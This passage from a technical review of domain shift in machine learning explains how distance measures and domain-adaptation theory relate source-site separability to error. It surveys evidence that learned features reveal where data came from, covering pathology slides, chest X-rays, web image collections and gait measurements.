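A Fréchet distance of 36 from one encoder and 9 from another doesn't show which separates the hospitals better, because the first encoder's features may just have larger values. MMD² has an upper limit, but hospitals A and C would reach it only if all of A's patches had identical features and all of C's had identical features far from A's. Completely separable hospitals usually score much lower. The proxy A-distance is easier to interpret because it can be converted into the share of patches that a classifier assigns to the correct hospital.

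The distances are convenient for small batches because they use every patch for the estimate instead of reserving some for training. But they don't always need fewer patches than a classifier to detect a difference. A classifier can use its training patches to find the one direction that separates the domains, while a fixed distance also picks up noise from all the other directions.

Computing time is rarely the deciding factor. With 10,000 patches from each hospital, MMD needs about 200 million comparisons, which a modern computer handles easily. Gretton and colleagues also give a version whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of patches, though its estimate is noisier. Exact Wasserstein distances become slow to compute with far fewer patches, so researchers often use a faster approximation, the Sinkhorn divergence.

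The precautions about patients and label mixes also apply to these distances, and a permutation test that shuffles whole patients works with any of them.

### Clustering scores and two-dimensional plots

The silhouette score measures how tightly patches from one domain cluster together. For each patch, let a be its average distance to the other patches from its own hospital, and b its average distance to the patches of the nearest other hospital. Its score is

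s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average over all patches ranges from −1 to 1. Values near 1 mean tight, well-separated clusters, and values near 0 are usually taken to mean overlap.

That reading can be badly wrong when there are many features. Suppose there are 512 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and one of them is shifted by 6 at hospital C. A patch is then about 32.0 from others at its own hospital and 32.6 from those at the other, so the silhouette is 0.02. A linear classifier would still identify the correct hospital for 99.9% of the patches.

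Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025), in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, describe another failure in single-cell data. Biologists often merge batches of cells from several laboratories and use the silhouette to check that the batches have mixed. But the silhouette's b term uses only the nearest other batch. If four batches form two overlapping pairs that are far apart, every cell still overlaps with some other batch and scores near 0, so the batches appear well mixed despite the large gap. They avoid this by averaging the distance over all the other batches. They also warn that a batch containing several cell types isn't one compact cluster, which makes its score erratic. The same would apply to a hospital with both tumour and normal tissue.

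Researchers often show domain separation with a t-SNE or UMAP plot. Both methods arrange the feature vectors in two dimensions while trying to keep near neighbours together. If the points form a separate cluster for each hospital, the features probably encode the hospital, but the plot can't show how strongly.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the possible t-SNE plots unchanged. If all patches from the same hospital are 1 apart and patches from different hospitals are 2 apart, the silhouette is 0.5. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance changes the distances to about 31.64 and 31.69, and the silhouette falls to 0.0015, but both datasets can produce exactly the same plot. Bergam and colleagues also show that adding a single point to high-dimensional data can destroy the clusters visible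 in the plot.

Plots can hide separation too. In Vanchhay and colleagues' t-SNE plot, the hospital clusters disappear once each hospital's average is removed, but the nearest-neighbour classifier still identifies many of the hospitals. In a UMAP plot in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025), the encoder UNI appeared to be free of scanner bias, but the paper's quantitative results contradicted this. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) found that clusters and outliers in such plots changed between runs on some datasets, while on others the plots were very stable despite fitting noise.

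A score computed from a t-SNE plot measures separation in the plot, which may differ from separation in the original features. Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo (2025), in *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping*, used t-SNE to reduce the features of 621 slides from two Spanish hospitals to two dimensions, then calculated the silhouette score by hospital. The eight encoders scored from 0.028 to 0.686. These scores had a correlation of 0.89 in absolute value with a separate measure of robustness, so the ranking of encoders is probably informative. But the score of 0.028 doesn't establish that the hospital can't be identified from the original features.

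### Distances for a single image

Another group of distances asks whether one new patch is unusual compared with the source patches. The Mahalanobis distance of a feature vector z is

D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

where μ and Σ are the source mean and covariance. With one feature, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. A nearest-neighbour score instead uses the distance from z to its k-th closest source patch, which makes no assumption about the shape of the source distribution.

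These scores are useful for catching a blurred slide or the wrong kind of tissue, which would hardly affect the MMD of a large batch, but they are much weaker at showing that two populations differ. Suppose one feature has mean 0 at the source and mean 1 at C, with a standard deviation of 1 at both. A threshold that flags 5% of source patches flags only 17% of C's. Yet with 200 independent patches from each, the difference between the sample means is ten times its standard error.

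The populations can differ even when no patch looks unusual. If C's values have the same mean as the source but a tenth of the spread, nearly all of them lie in the most typical part of the source distribution. A domain classifier that labels every value within 0.22 of the mean as "C" would be 90% accurate.

The developer can still pool single-image scores over a batch and compare their distribution with that of the source scores. *Discovering Distribution Shifts using Latent Space Representations*, by Betthauser, Chajewska and colleagues, works with groups from the start. One of its tests summarises many subsamples of each dataset and classifies each one as in or out of distribution.

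### RADAR

Most of these measures use features from one layer. Cadet, Nowak and Chin (2026), in *RADAR*, propose a distance based on how features change from layer to layer in a frozen model. The name stands for Relative Angular Divergence Across Representations. To compare domains A and B:

1. Save every image's features at each layer.
2. Pair images from A with other images from A, and separately with images from B.
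3. For each pair (x, x′) and each layer, mark three points: p, the features of x at that layer; q, the features of x′ at that layer; and r, the features of x at the next layer.
4. Record the angle between the steps p→q and q→r, and the relative extra length of the detour through q, which is (‖pq‖ + ‖qr‖ − ‖pr‖)/‖pr‖.
5. Repeat over 13 consecutive layers. The 12 steps between layers give 24 numbers per pair.
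6. Fit a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the numbers from the A–A pairs and another to those from the A–B pairs. RADAR is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two mixtures, an average log-ratio of their densities, computed in both directions and combined.

Cadet and colleagues tested whether RADAR could pick useful extra training data. For a target domain such as photographs, they trained a small classifier on the target's images plus those of one other domain, such as sketches, and measured the gain in accuracy over training on the target alone. A useful distance should be smaller when the gain is larger, so the two should correlate negatively. On DomainNet, a collection of photographs, drawings and other image styles, the average Spearman correlation was −0.53 with features from the image model CLIP and −0.44 with those from DINOv3. The correlation was much weaker on OfficeHome,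 a set of pictures of everyday objects, at −0.12 and −0.04. On PACS, another set of image styles, it was positive instead of negative, at 0.10 and 0.15. These figures come from few comparisons, since PACS has only four domains and therefore 12 combinations of target and extra domain.

The results depended heavily on the final step. Cadet and colleagues replaced the mixtures with a Gaussian-kernel MMD on the same angles and lengths. Its correlations on DomainNet were about 0.6 worse than those of a simple distance between domain averages, but on text data it did much better than that baseline.

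RADAR's standard procedure uses class labels to choose the pairs, which would be a problem for an unlabelled batch from hospital C. Choosing pairs at random worked almost as well on DomainNet, so the labels may not be essential. The training data included the target domain in every run, which is a more serious limitation for pre-deployment use. The experiments did not test whether RADAR predicts the performance drop at a site that supplied no training data.

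## Does theory say that separable domains mean more errors?

Theory links separable domains to more errors only in a limited sense. The best-known theorem on the subject gives an upper bound on a classifier's error at a new hospital. This bound rises as the hospitals' features become easier to tell apart, even if the error does not.

### The Ben-David bound

In their 2010 paper, Ben-David and colleagues consider a whole family of task classifiers, such as every linear probe that a developer could fit to one encoder's features. They prove that for any classifier h in the family,

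ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½D + λ

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the classifier's error rates on source and target patches.

D, which the paper writes as d_HΔH, is a divergence between the two domains. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some fraction of source patches and some fraction of target patches. D is twice the largest difference between these two fractions across all pairs, so it lies between 0 and 2.

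The last term, λ, is the joint error, the lowest sum of source and target error that a single classifier in the family can reach. If pathologists at hospital C label many patches differently from those at A and B, λ is large, because no classifier can agree with both groups.

The proof is short. Let h* be the classifier that reaches λ.

1. If h mislabels one of C's patches, either h* mislabels it too or the two classifiers disagree. So h's target error is at most h*'s target error plus their rate of disagreement at C.
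2. By the definition of D, their rate of disagreement at C is at most ½D higher than at the source.
3. Whenever they disagree on a source patch, one of them is wrong. So their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors.
4. Adding these up gives h's source error, ½D, and h*'s errors in both domains, which sum to λ.

The guarantee is useful when all three terms are small. With a source error of 0.05, a D of 0.1 and a λ of 0.02, the classifier's error at C can't exceed 0.12.

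### What a distance of 1.6 implies

Researchers usually substitute the proxy A-distance for D. With a source error of 0.05, a distance of 1.6 and a joint error of 0.02, the bound is 0.05 + 0.80 + 0.02 = 0.87. If the true error at C is 0.07, the bound holds but is useless, since a coin toss between "tumour" and "normal" has an error of only 0.5. The bound would fall below 0.5 only if the distance were under 0.86, which means a domain classifier less than 72% accurate. Pathology features usually separate hospitals much more clearly than that.

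Even 0.87 isn't a guarantee, because the proxy A-distance can be well below D. The proxy comes from a single boundary between the hospitals, while D depends on where two task classifiers disagree. For two linear classifiers, that is the region between their boundaries. One classifier may always answer "normal", and then the two disagree wherever the other answers "tumour", which is everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. D therefore covers every region that a linear domain classifier can mark out, and many more.

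In the earlier example with doubled spread, the best flat boundary between A and C gives a distance of 0.32. But two parallel boundaries, one on each side of the centre, enclose 83% of A's patches and 50% of C's, so D is at least 0.65.

Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that their domain classifier gives a lower bound on D, while the theorem requires an upper bound, which is intractable to compute for linear classifiers. In the worst case D is 2, and the ceiling in the example becomes 1.07. The finite-sample version of the theorem also adds a margin for sampling error, about 4 with 512 features and 10,000 patches per domain.

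An experiment on telling positive Amazon product reviews from negative ones used the distance as a rough guide. Clothing was the target and other products were the sources. For books and DVDs, the distance term alone was well above ½, so the bound put no useful limit on the error. But more distant sources gave higher target error. Here λ was small enough to ignore, because words of praise mean much the same whatever the product.

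*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, draws the same limited conclusion, that the bound is loose if a domain classifier can easily tell source data from target data. A loose bound is compatible with either high or low error.

### Separable but harmless

The simplest harmless case is the one described earlier, a shift parallel to the tumour boundary, which changes no scores. Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *GRIT*, give a bound that reflects this. They divide feature space into stable directions, in which the relation between features and labels is the same everywhere, and unstable ones, such as a direction that records the stain. For a linear classifier with weights w,

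target risk ≤ source risk + C + ρ‖w_U‖

Risk here is the average logistic loss, which penalizes a mistake more when the model is more confident in it. C is the effect of any change in the stable features, ρ is the size of the shift in the unstable directions, and ‖w_U‖ is the length of the part of w that lies in those directions.

If C's stain moves the features by 10 units and ‖w_U‖ is 0.01, the shift adds at most 0.1 to the loss. If ‖w_U‖ is zero, the shift adds nothing, however far the features move.

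Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, make the same point about classifiers that are insensitive to the shifted features. They also found two test sets at nearly equal distances with accuracies of 61% and 47%.

Separating the domains can be necessary for accuracy. If tumours are more common at one hospital than at another, features that identify tumours also partly identify the hospital, and an encoder that removed this difference would lose some of the information needed to detect tumours.

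### Inseparable and wrong

Ajakan and colleagues read the theory as suggesting that features transfer well when an algorithm can't learn to identify the domain from them. But useless features can easily meet that condition. An encoder that gives every patch the same vector makes all hospitals indistinguishable, though the developer would notice, because it would also fail on the source data. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed a case in which the source data would not reveal the failure.

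Their example has a single feature x. Call the two classes tumour and normal:

| | Values of x | Tumour when | Values after alignment | Tumour after alignment when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source | −1 to 0, evenly spread | x is above −½ | 0 to 1, evenly spread | above ½ |
| Target | 1 to 2, evenly spread | x is below 1½ | 0 to 1, evenly spread | at or below ½ |

Before alignment, a threshold at 0.5 separates the domains perfectly, so the proxy A-distance is 2. Yet the simple rule "tumour if x is between −0.5 and 1.5" makes no errors in either domain.

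The alignment adds 1 to every source value and subtracts 1 from every target value. This gives both domains the same average, which seems a sensible way to correct for a difference between scanners. The distributions are then identical and the distance is 0, but every value that means tumour in the source means normal in the target. Any classifier is right about a given value in exactly one domain, so its source and target errors sum to 1. A developer who trains a classifier to a source error of 0.02 gets a target error of 0.98.

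This is consistent with the Ben-David bound, because alignment reduced D to 0 but raised λ from 0 to 1. Measuring λ requires target labels.

*Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka, 2020) shows that a flexible encoder can find such a harmful alignment by itself. In its two-dimensional example, a complicated non-linear encoder aligns the domains perfectly and makes no errors on the source, but mislabels every target point. A linear encoder leaves a slight mismatch between the domains but labels the target correctly. The paper therefore adds a term for the encoder's flexibility to the bound.

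### When the label mix differs

The classes in the table are equally common in both domains. Zhao and colleagues also prove that alignment has a cost whenever the proportions differ:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½(J_Y − J_Z)²

J_Y is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the label proportions of the two domains, and it runs from 0 to 1. J_Z is the same distance between their features. The bound applies when J_Y is at least as large as J_Z. With 50% tumour in the source and 10% at C, J_Y is about 0.38. If the features are indistinguishable, J_Z is 0 and the errors on the two domains must sum to at least 0.07.

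The actual error is much higher. If the features have the same distribution at both hospitals, the classifier labels the same share of patches as tumour at both, say 30%. It must then mislabel at least 20% of the source patches and 20% of C's. Whatever the share, the two error rates sum to at least 0.4. A classifier with no source errors would label half of C's patches as tumour and mislabel at least 40% of all C's patches. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods designed to achieve both aligned features and low source error "fundamentally flawed" when label proportions differ.

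Zhao and colleagues tested this on three sets of handwritten or photographed digits, with some digits more common in one set than in another. They trained networks to hide which set an image came from. Accuracy on the target set rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. The decline is consistent with their theorem, but ordinary overfitting could also contribute. The bound can also be 0 when the errors are large, as in their one-feature example, where the proportions are equal and the errors sum to 1.

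### When separation does matter

Separation is dangerous when the task classifier exploits it, as in the stain shortcut described earlier. Suppose that 90% of A's patches and 10% of B's contain tumour, the two hospitals supply equal numbers of patches, and the stain identifies the hospital. A classifier that uses only the stain has a source error of 10%, while one that uses only the cells might have an error of 12% at every hospital. Training to minimise source error will therefore favour the stain classifier. At hospital C, where the stain resembles B's and half of the patches contain tumour, the stain classifier labels every patch normal and has an error of 50%, while the cell classifier's error is still 12%.

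C's stain is indistinguishable from B's here, so comparing C with B alone would give no warning. The warning sign is that A and B are separable and have different label mixes, both of which the developer can measure before C sends any slides.

The developer still needs to know whether the classifier uses the stain. For a linear probe, they can subtract the average feature vector of one hospital's normal patches from the other's and take the dot product with w. This gives the average difference in tumour score between normal patches from A and B. A value near zero is reassuring about this difference, although C may differ in some other direction. A large value could come from the stain or from real differences in normal tissue between the two hospitals.

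Separation also matters when it means the source data don't cover C's patches. Suppose the labelling rule is the same everywhere, and no kind of patch is more than r times as common at C as in the source. The classifier's error at C is then at most r times its source error, because each kind of mistake becomes at most r times as frequent. *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (2026) proves the corresponding result for squared error in excess of the best possible predictor's.

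In the example with 50% and 10% tumour, normal patches are 1.8 times as common at C as in the source data. If the features identify tumours perfectly and the source error is 5%, the error at C is at most 9%. The Ben-David upper bound for the same hospitals is at least 45%, because D is at least 0.8.

But r must be large when the domains are highly separable. If a domain classifier has a true accuracy of a, r is at least 1/(2(1 − a)). At 90% accuracy, r is at least 5, so with a source error of 5%, the upper bound on the error at C is at least 25%. At 99% accuracy, r is at least 50, which puts the bound above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. If the domains don't overlap at all, the source data provide no direct evidence about any of C's patches. A classifier trained on the source data may still extrapolate correctly, as it does when the shift is parallel to its decision boundary.

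Distances such as MMD don't measure whether the source covers the target. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) compares two pairs of domains. In the first pair, the source covers the whole target but the densities differ. In the second, part of the target lies outside the source. MMD is smaller for the second pair, even though only the first provides enough information to learn the target's labels. Johansson and colleagues propose measuring the share of the target that falls where source data are scarce, minus the share of the source that falls there. This difference is 0 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second. Calculating it requires estimating the source density, which is hard with hundreds of features.

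### Newer bounds

Recent theory mostly replaces the worst case over all pairs of classifiers with something closer to the classifier in use.

*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) builds on disagreement discrepancy, a method Rosenfeld and Garg published in 2023. The developer trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the deployed one on source patches and disagree with it as often as possible on target patches. The increase in disagreement from source to target replaces ½D. If the critic can agree with the deployed classifier on source patches while contradicting half of its answers at C, the source data don't establish whether those answers are correct.

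This assumes that the true labels disagree with the deployed classifier no more than the critic does, and that one labelling rule fits both domains, which sets λ to zero. Under these assumptions, the margin for sampling error is only about 0.03 with 10,000 patches per domain.

Mishra and Liu add a domain classifier, but they don't treat separability itself as the danger. When the domains overlap, the critic has to agree with the deployed classifier on some patches and disagree with it on similar ones. They therefore weight each target patch by its probability of coming from the target, so patches that resemble the source get little weight.

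Most tests of the method used image benchmarks. The table gives the average gap between predicted and true accuracy, in percentage points, and how often the prediction was safe, meaning no higher than the true accuracy. "Scores" marks results from a critic trained on the classifier's class scores instead of its features. Some of the networks were trained to hide the domain.

| Method | Gap, other networks | Safe | Gap, domain-hiding networks | Safe |
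| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original method, features | 28 | 100% | 19 | 100% |
| ODD, features | 25 | 99% | 17 | 93% |
| Original method, scores | 15 | 99% | 9 | 75% |
| ODD, scores | 12 | 93% | 7 | 73% |
| Thresholded confidence | 7 | 29% | 8 | 20% |

The last row shows accuracy estimated from the classifier's own confidence. These estimates are the closest for the other networks, but they are usually too high. The critics overestimate accuracy far less often, but with features, their estimates are far too low. ODD's predictions are less reliable for networks that hide the domain. Mishra and Liu explain that the features of these networks appear to overlap even if the network has lost information about the target, so the critic overestimates accuracy. Low separability can therefore make this kind of estimate too optimistic.

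Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, address another weakness. Zhao and colleagues had offered an upper bound that replaces λ with the difference between the source and target labelling rules. But if the domains don't overlap, the source rule has no definite value on the target's patches, so the difference is arbitrary. Chen and Xia instead match each source point with nearby target points, using a smoothed version of the Wasserstein distance, and compare the labels of matched points:

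target error ≤ source error + (sensitivity × distance moved) + (constant × difference in labels)

They tested this on predicting the heat stability of enzymes. They trained a network on the largest enzyme family and applied it to 179 others, and the errors mostly fell just below the bound. This is much tighter than 0.87 against 0.07. But computing the difference in labels requires target labels, and a developer who has those can measure the error directly, so the bound is more useful for explaining a drop in performance than for predicting one. Its sensitivity term also uses the steepest change in the classifier's output in any direction, so a harmless shift parallel to the tumour boundary raises the bound as much as a harmful one across it.

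*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) separates the effect of the label mix from the effect of the features. To bound the effect of the label mix, it multiplies the size of the change in each class's share by the classifier's error on that class, then adds the results. Suppose a classifier mislabels 8% of tumour patches and 2% of normal ones. Its overall error is 5% when half of the patches contain tumour. If the tumour share falls to 10%, the formula adds 0.4 × 0.08 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.04, so the upper bound on the error is 9%. The actual error falls to 2.6%, because more of the patches are normal and the classifier mislabels those less often.

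### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

A developer cannot use any of these results to calculate the error at C from unlabelled slides alone. Johansson and colleagues give an example with two measurements, which could be stain darkness and cell size. A patch is tumour if its cells are large. In the source, every tumour patch has a light stain and every normal patch has a dark one, while at C the stains are reversed. One encoder keeps only cell size and another keeps only stain darkness.

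With either encoder, the features have the same distribution at both hospitals, and a classifier can use them to label the source without error. At C, the classifier that uses cell size makes no errors and the one that uses the stain is always wrong. The developer could see from the original measurements that C has combinations of stain and cell size that never occur in the source. But both classifiers fit the source labels perfectly, and C's unlabelled patches don't show which one is right.

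*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents two general theorems of this kind. Both concern learners that have labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and both assume that the labelling rule is the same in the two domains. Also assuming that λ is small doesn't guarantee success, and neither does assuming instead that D is small. In each case, there are problems on which the learner's target error exceeds ½ with a probability of more than ½. If λ and D are both small, the Ben-David bound applies even if the labelling rules differ. The developer can estimate D roughly, but has to assume that λ is small.

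Any estimate of target error therefore depends on an assumption about the labels. Chuang and colleagues assume that they can train a set of accurate "check" models. They estimate the deployed classifier's error as its largest disagreement with any of these models. If every check model has a target error of at most 5%, the estimate is within 5 percentage points of the classifier's true target error. Confirming that the check models meet this limit would again require labels from C.

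## How often do learned features reveal where the data came from?

In most of the image collections that researchers have tested, a classifier can identify an image's source far more often than guessing would. Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros introduced this experiment in 2011 as a game called "Name That Dataset". They reasoned that image collections should be hard to tell apart if each is a fair sample of the visual world. They trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, on hand-designed descriptions of images from 12 widely used collections. Its accuracy was well above the 8% expected from guessing.

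### Photographs from the web

Over the next decade, researchers built much larger and more varied collections. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the test of naming the collection an image came from, using three of them: YFCC, which comes from the photo site Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which come from the wider web. They trained a modern network on a million images from each collection and tested it on 10,000 others from each. It was right 84.7% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. With six collections, the network's accuracy was 69.2%, against 16.7% for guessing.

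As a control, Liu and He drew three "datasets" at random from YFCC alone and trained a network to tell them apart. The network could memorise the training images if there weren't too many, but its accuracy on new images stayed at about 33%, which is chance. The 84.7% accuracy on the actual collections must therefore come from real differences between them.

A model trained for another purpose might discard the information that this network used to identify an image's source. To check, Liu and He froze a masked autoencoder, a network that learns without labels by filling in hidden parts of images, and fitted a linear classifier to its features. Accuracy was 76.2% when the autoencoder had not been trained on the three collections and 78.4% when it had. Training the same type of network directly on the source labels gave 82.9%, so the frozen features had kept most of the information.

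It is less clear what information reveals the source. Liu and He blurred the images, recoloured them and added noise, and accuracy stayed above 75%. They took this as evidence that the network used more than low-level traces such as those left by compression. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) disagree in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, pointing out that the collections differ in typical image size and that resizing every image to 224 × 224 pixels leaves traces that depend on the original size.

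Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks on the same collections, then showed them computer-generated textures that depicted nothing. The networks assigned 75–83% of the 100 × 100 textures to DataComp, where images of that size are common. They assigned about half of the 640 × 640 textures to CC, where larger images are more common.

In another test, they shrank each image, enlarged it again and subtracted the original. Networks trained only on these differences were 88–89% accurate, compared with 84–87% for networks trained on the images themselves. But the differences also contain the fine detail lost in shrinking, including the edges of objects, so they still carry some of the images' content. When Saleknia and Sabokrou instead shrank every image to 112 × 112 before enlarging it to 224 × 224, accuracy fell to 68–72%, still about twice the chance level. Image size probably explains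 much of the original result, but these tests don't show that it explains the whole result.

Saleknia and Sabokrou also tested frozen features from DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels. A linear classifier correctly identified which collection an image came from 66.9% of the time, compared with 85.7% when they also retrained the last part of the encoder. Sorting the features into three clusters, without using the source labels, matched the collections only 47.0% of the time. They conclude that the collections differ little in subject matter and recommend clustering as the better measure.

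However, clustering would be a poor check before deployment. It finds the largest groupings in the features, which might be people and landscapes, and can miss a smaller difference between sources. The linear classifier found such a difference in the same features, and a classifier trained for another task could find it too.

### Cancer slides

*The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) examined slides from more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer. The slides came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive of tumour samples from many hospitals. Researchers often train and test pathology models on this archive alone. For breast cancer, 14 hospitals had each submitted at least 20 slides.

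Researchers trained a network to predict which hospital had submitted a slide, then tested it on other slides from the same hospitals. The AUROC for distinguishing one hospital from the rest, averaged over hospitals, ranged from 0.964 for squamous lung cancer to 0.998 for kidney cancer. A network given only clinical information, such as age, ancestry and tumour stage, averaged 0.623, so known differences between the patients can't account for most of the signal. Hospitals also differ in how they preserve tissue, how long they stain it and which scanners they use.

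The usual remedy is stain normalisation, in which software recolours every slide to a common standard. Howard and colleagues tried four versions, two of which removed colour altogether. With all four, the average AUROC for identifying the hospital stayed above 0.850 for every cancer. Normalisation made some colour statistics more alike across hospitals but had little effect on texture, such as how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels.

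The outcomes that researchers want to predict also varied by hospital. Among the breast cancer patients, these included hormone-receptor status, mutations in the gene TP53 and three-year survival without progression. A network could therefore predict these outcomes partly by recognising the hospital. Randomly splitting patients into training and test sets would not expose this, because both sets would contain slides from the same hospitals.

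### Preserved-site cross-validation

In ordinary threefold cross-validation, the developer divides the patients into three groups, trains on two, tests on the third, and repeats this until each group has been tested. Howard and colleagues proposed a version in which all patients from one hospital go into the same group, so no hospital supplies both training and test slides in the same round. Unlike leave-one-site-out testing, it puts several hospitals in each group, which is practical when many hospitals contributed only a few slides.

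The groups should also have similar proportions of each outcome. Howard and colleagues therefore search for the assignment of hospitals that minimises

error = Σ (N_fc − N_f/k)²

where N_fc is the number of patients with outcome f in group c, N_f is the total number with that outcome, k is the number of groups, and the sum covers every outcome and group.

Suppose four hospitals have 40 patients each, of whom 30, 10, 25 and 15 have a certain mutation. If the hospitals are split into two pairs, each pair should ideally contain 40 patients with the mutation and 40 without. Pairing the first hospital with the second and the third with the fourth achieves this, so the error is 0. Pairing the first with the third puts 55 patients with the mutation in one group and 25 in the other. All four counts are then off by 15, so the error is 4 × 15² = 900.

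Howard and colleagues trained networks to predict 58 outcomes and compared the two kinds of split. Keeping hospitals together lowered the AUROC by 0.069 on average, with changes ranging from a gain of 0.042 to a loss of 0.291. Ordinary cross-validation had suggested that 56 of the outcomes were predictable. With hospitals kept together, 20 of these were no longer significantly better than guessing. Some of the larger changes were:

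| Outcome | Cancer | AUROC, ordinary split | AUROC, hospitals kept together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry | Squamous lung | 0.789 | 0.504 |
| RHOA mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| ALK gene fusion | Squamous lung | 0.678 | 0.404 |
| Mucinous tumour type | Colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |

The effect on ancestry suggests a shortcut, and breast cancer slides from the University of Chicago provide more direct evidence. Chicago was the only hospital where most of the breast cancer patients had African ancestry (17 of 20). Networks made significantly more false predictions of African ancestry there with an ordinary split than when each hospital's patients were kept together. One would expect this if the networks had learned to associate Chicago's slides with African ancestry, although only three patients there could be misclassified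 in this way.

Scores can fall for reasons other than a shortcut when each hospital's data is kept together. The new hospitals may have different patients, and a real association that exists at only one hospital will also disappear. Some of the mutations were so rare that chance could have affected their scores. The colorectal slides came from fewer hospitals, so the groups remained clearly uneven for seven outcomes. Even so, if a developer has data from many hospitals, Howard and colleagues' method gives a more realistic estimate of performance at a new hospital than a random split does.

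### Chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, had already found a similar problem in chest X-rays. They trained a network to identify which of three US hospital systems had taken an X-ray. It correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of test images from the two largest sources, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

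Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images but only 1.2% of NIH's, so ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 for pneumonia. A pneumonia network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on new images from the two combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images and 0.733 on NIH's. AUROC compares pairs of images, one with pneumonia and one without. The combined score is higher because in almost three-quarters of these pairs the image with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, so recognising the hospital is enough to rank them correctly.

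At the third system, Indiana University, the network scored 0.815, which is well below 0.931 but close to its score within Mount Sinai. It may have recognised pneumonia about as well in Indiana as before, and lost only the advantage it had gained from identifying the hospital.

Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by building training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rate was 5% at both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the training hospitals. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network's score rose on images from the training hospitals but not in Indiana. This is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than the 99.9% accuracy, because it shows that the pneumonia predictions depended on the hospital.

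Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, looked for the parts of an X-ray that identify its source. They took 100,000 frontal images from each of four public datasets, three American and one Spanish, and converted them to the same size and file format. No patient appeared in both the training and test data. They then removed different kinds of information and trained a ResNet-50 to identify the source dataset from what was left. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of each dataset's images that the network correctly identifies. Random guessing would score about 25.

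| What the network received | F1 score |
| --- | --- |
| Image cropped to the lungs, with the top corners blacked out | 99.3 |
| Lungs, heart and nearby vessels only | 99.0 |
| Cropped image, cut into patches and shuffled | 97.8 |
| Cropped image, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels | 93.7 |
| Outlines of organs and bones only | 88.6 |
| Cropped image, with every pixel shuffled | 62.5 |

Text markers at the edge of the film can't explain these results, since the network did almost as well with only the lungs and heart. Dack and Dai attribute the separation mainly to brightness and texture, and call anatomical structure largely irrelevant. The score for outlines is hard to reconcile with that, because outlines contain no brightness or texture from the original image. Any of several kinds of information seems to be enough to identify the dataset. In the Spanish dataset, for example, the lungs fill about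 33% of the picture, compared with 26–27% in the others. This difference could come from the patients or from how the images were cropped.

### Measurements of walking

The problem isn't limited to images or to features learned by a network. Sifat, Akter and colleagues (2026), in *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization*, studied 159 measurements from a pressure-sensitive walkway, such as those describing the timing and length of steps. The aim was to distinguish people with Parkinson's disease from people without it. The 133 participants came from three sites:

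| Site | With Parkinson's | Without Parkinson's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JHOC | 49 | 0 |
| Bayview | 0 | 49 |
| VA-Seattle | 16 | 19 |

Sifat and colleagues kept each participant's data entirely in either the training set or the test set of every split. A classifier using the walking measurements had an AUROC of 0.882, while one using only the site reached 0.955. Adding the walking measurements to a classifier that used site, age and sex did not improve it.

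Within VA-Seattle, the only site with both groups, the walking measurements gave an AUROC of 0.668, with a 95% interval from 0.477 to 0.836. A classifier trained on the other two sites and tested at VA-Seattle scored 0.576, with an interval from 0.375 to 0.770. Both intervals include 0.5, so it remains unclear whether the measurements detect Parkinson's.

To test whether the measurements also identified the site, Sifat and colleagues compared sites within one diagnosis at a time. Among people with Parkinson's, the measurements distinguished JHOC from VA-Seattle with an AUROC of 0.956. Among those without it, they distinguished Bayview from VA-Seattle with an AUROC of 0.883. Age and sex alone gave 0.848 in the second comparison. The Bayview participants were on average 11 years older, so age may explain much of the apparent site signal there. All three sites used the same equipment models,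 software and protocol, so sites can still be distinguishable when their equipment is standardised.

### Test prompts and real use

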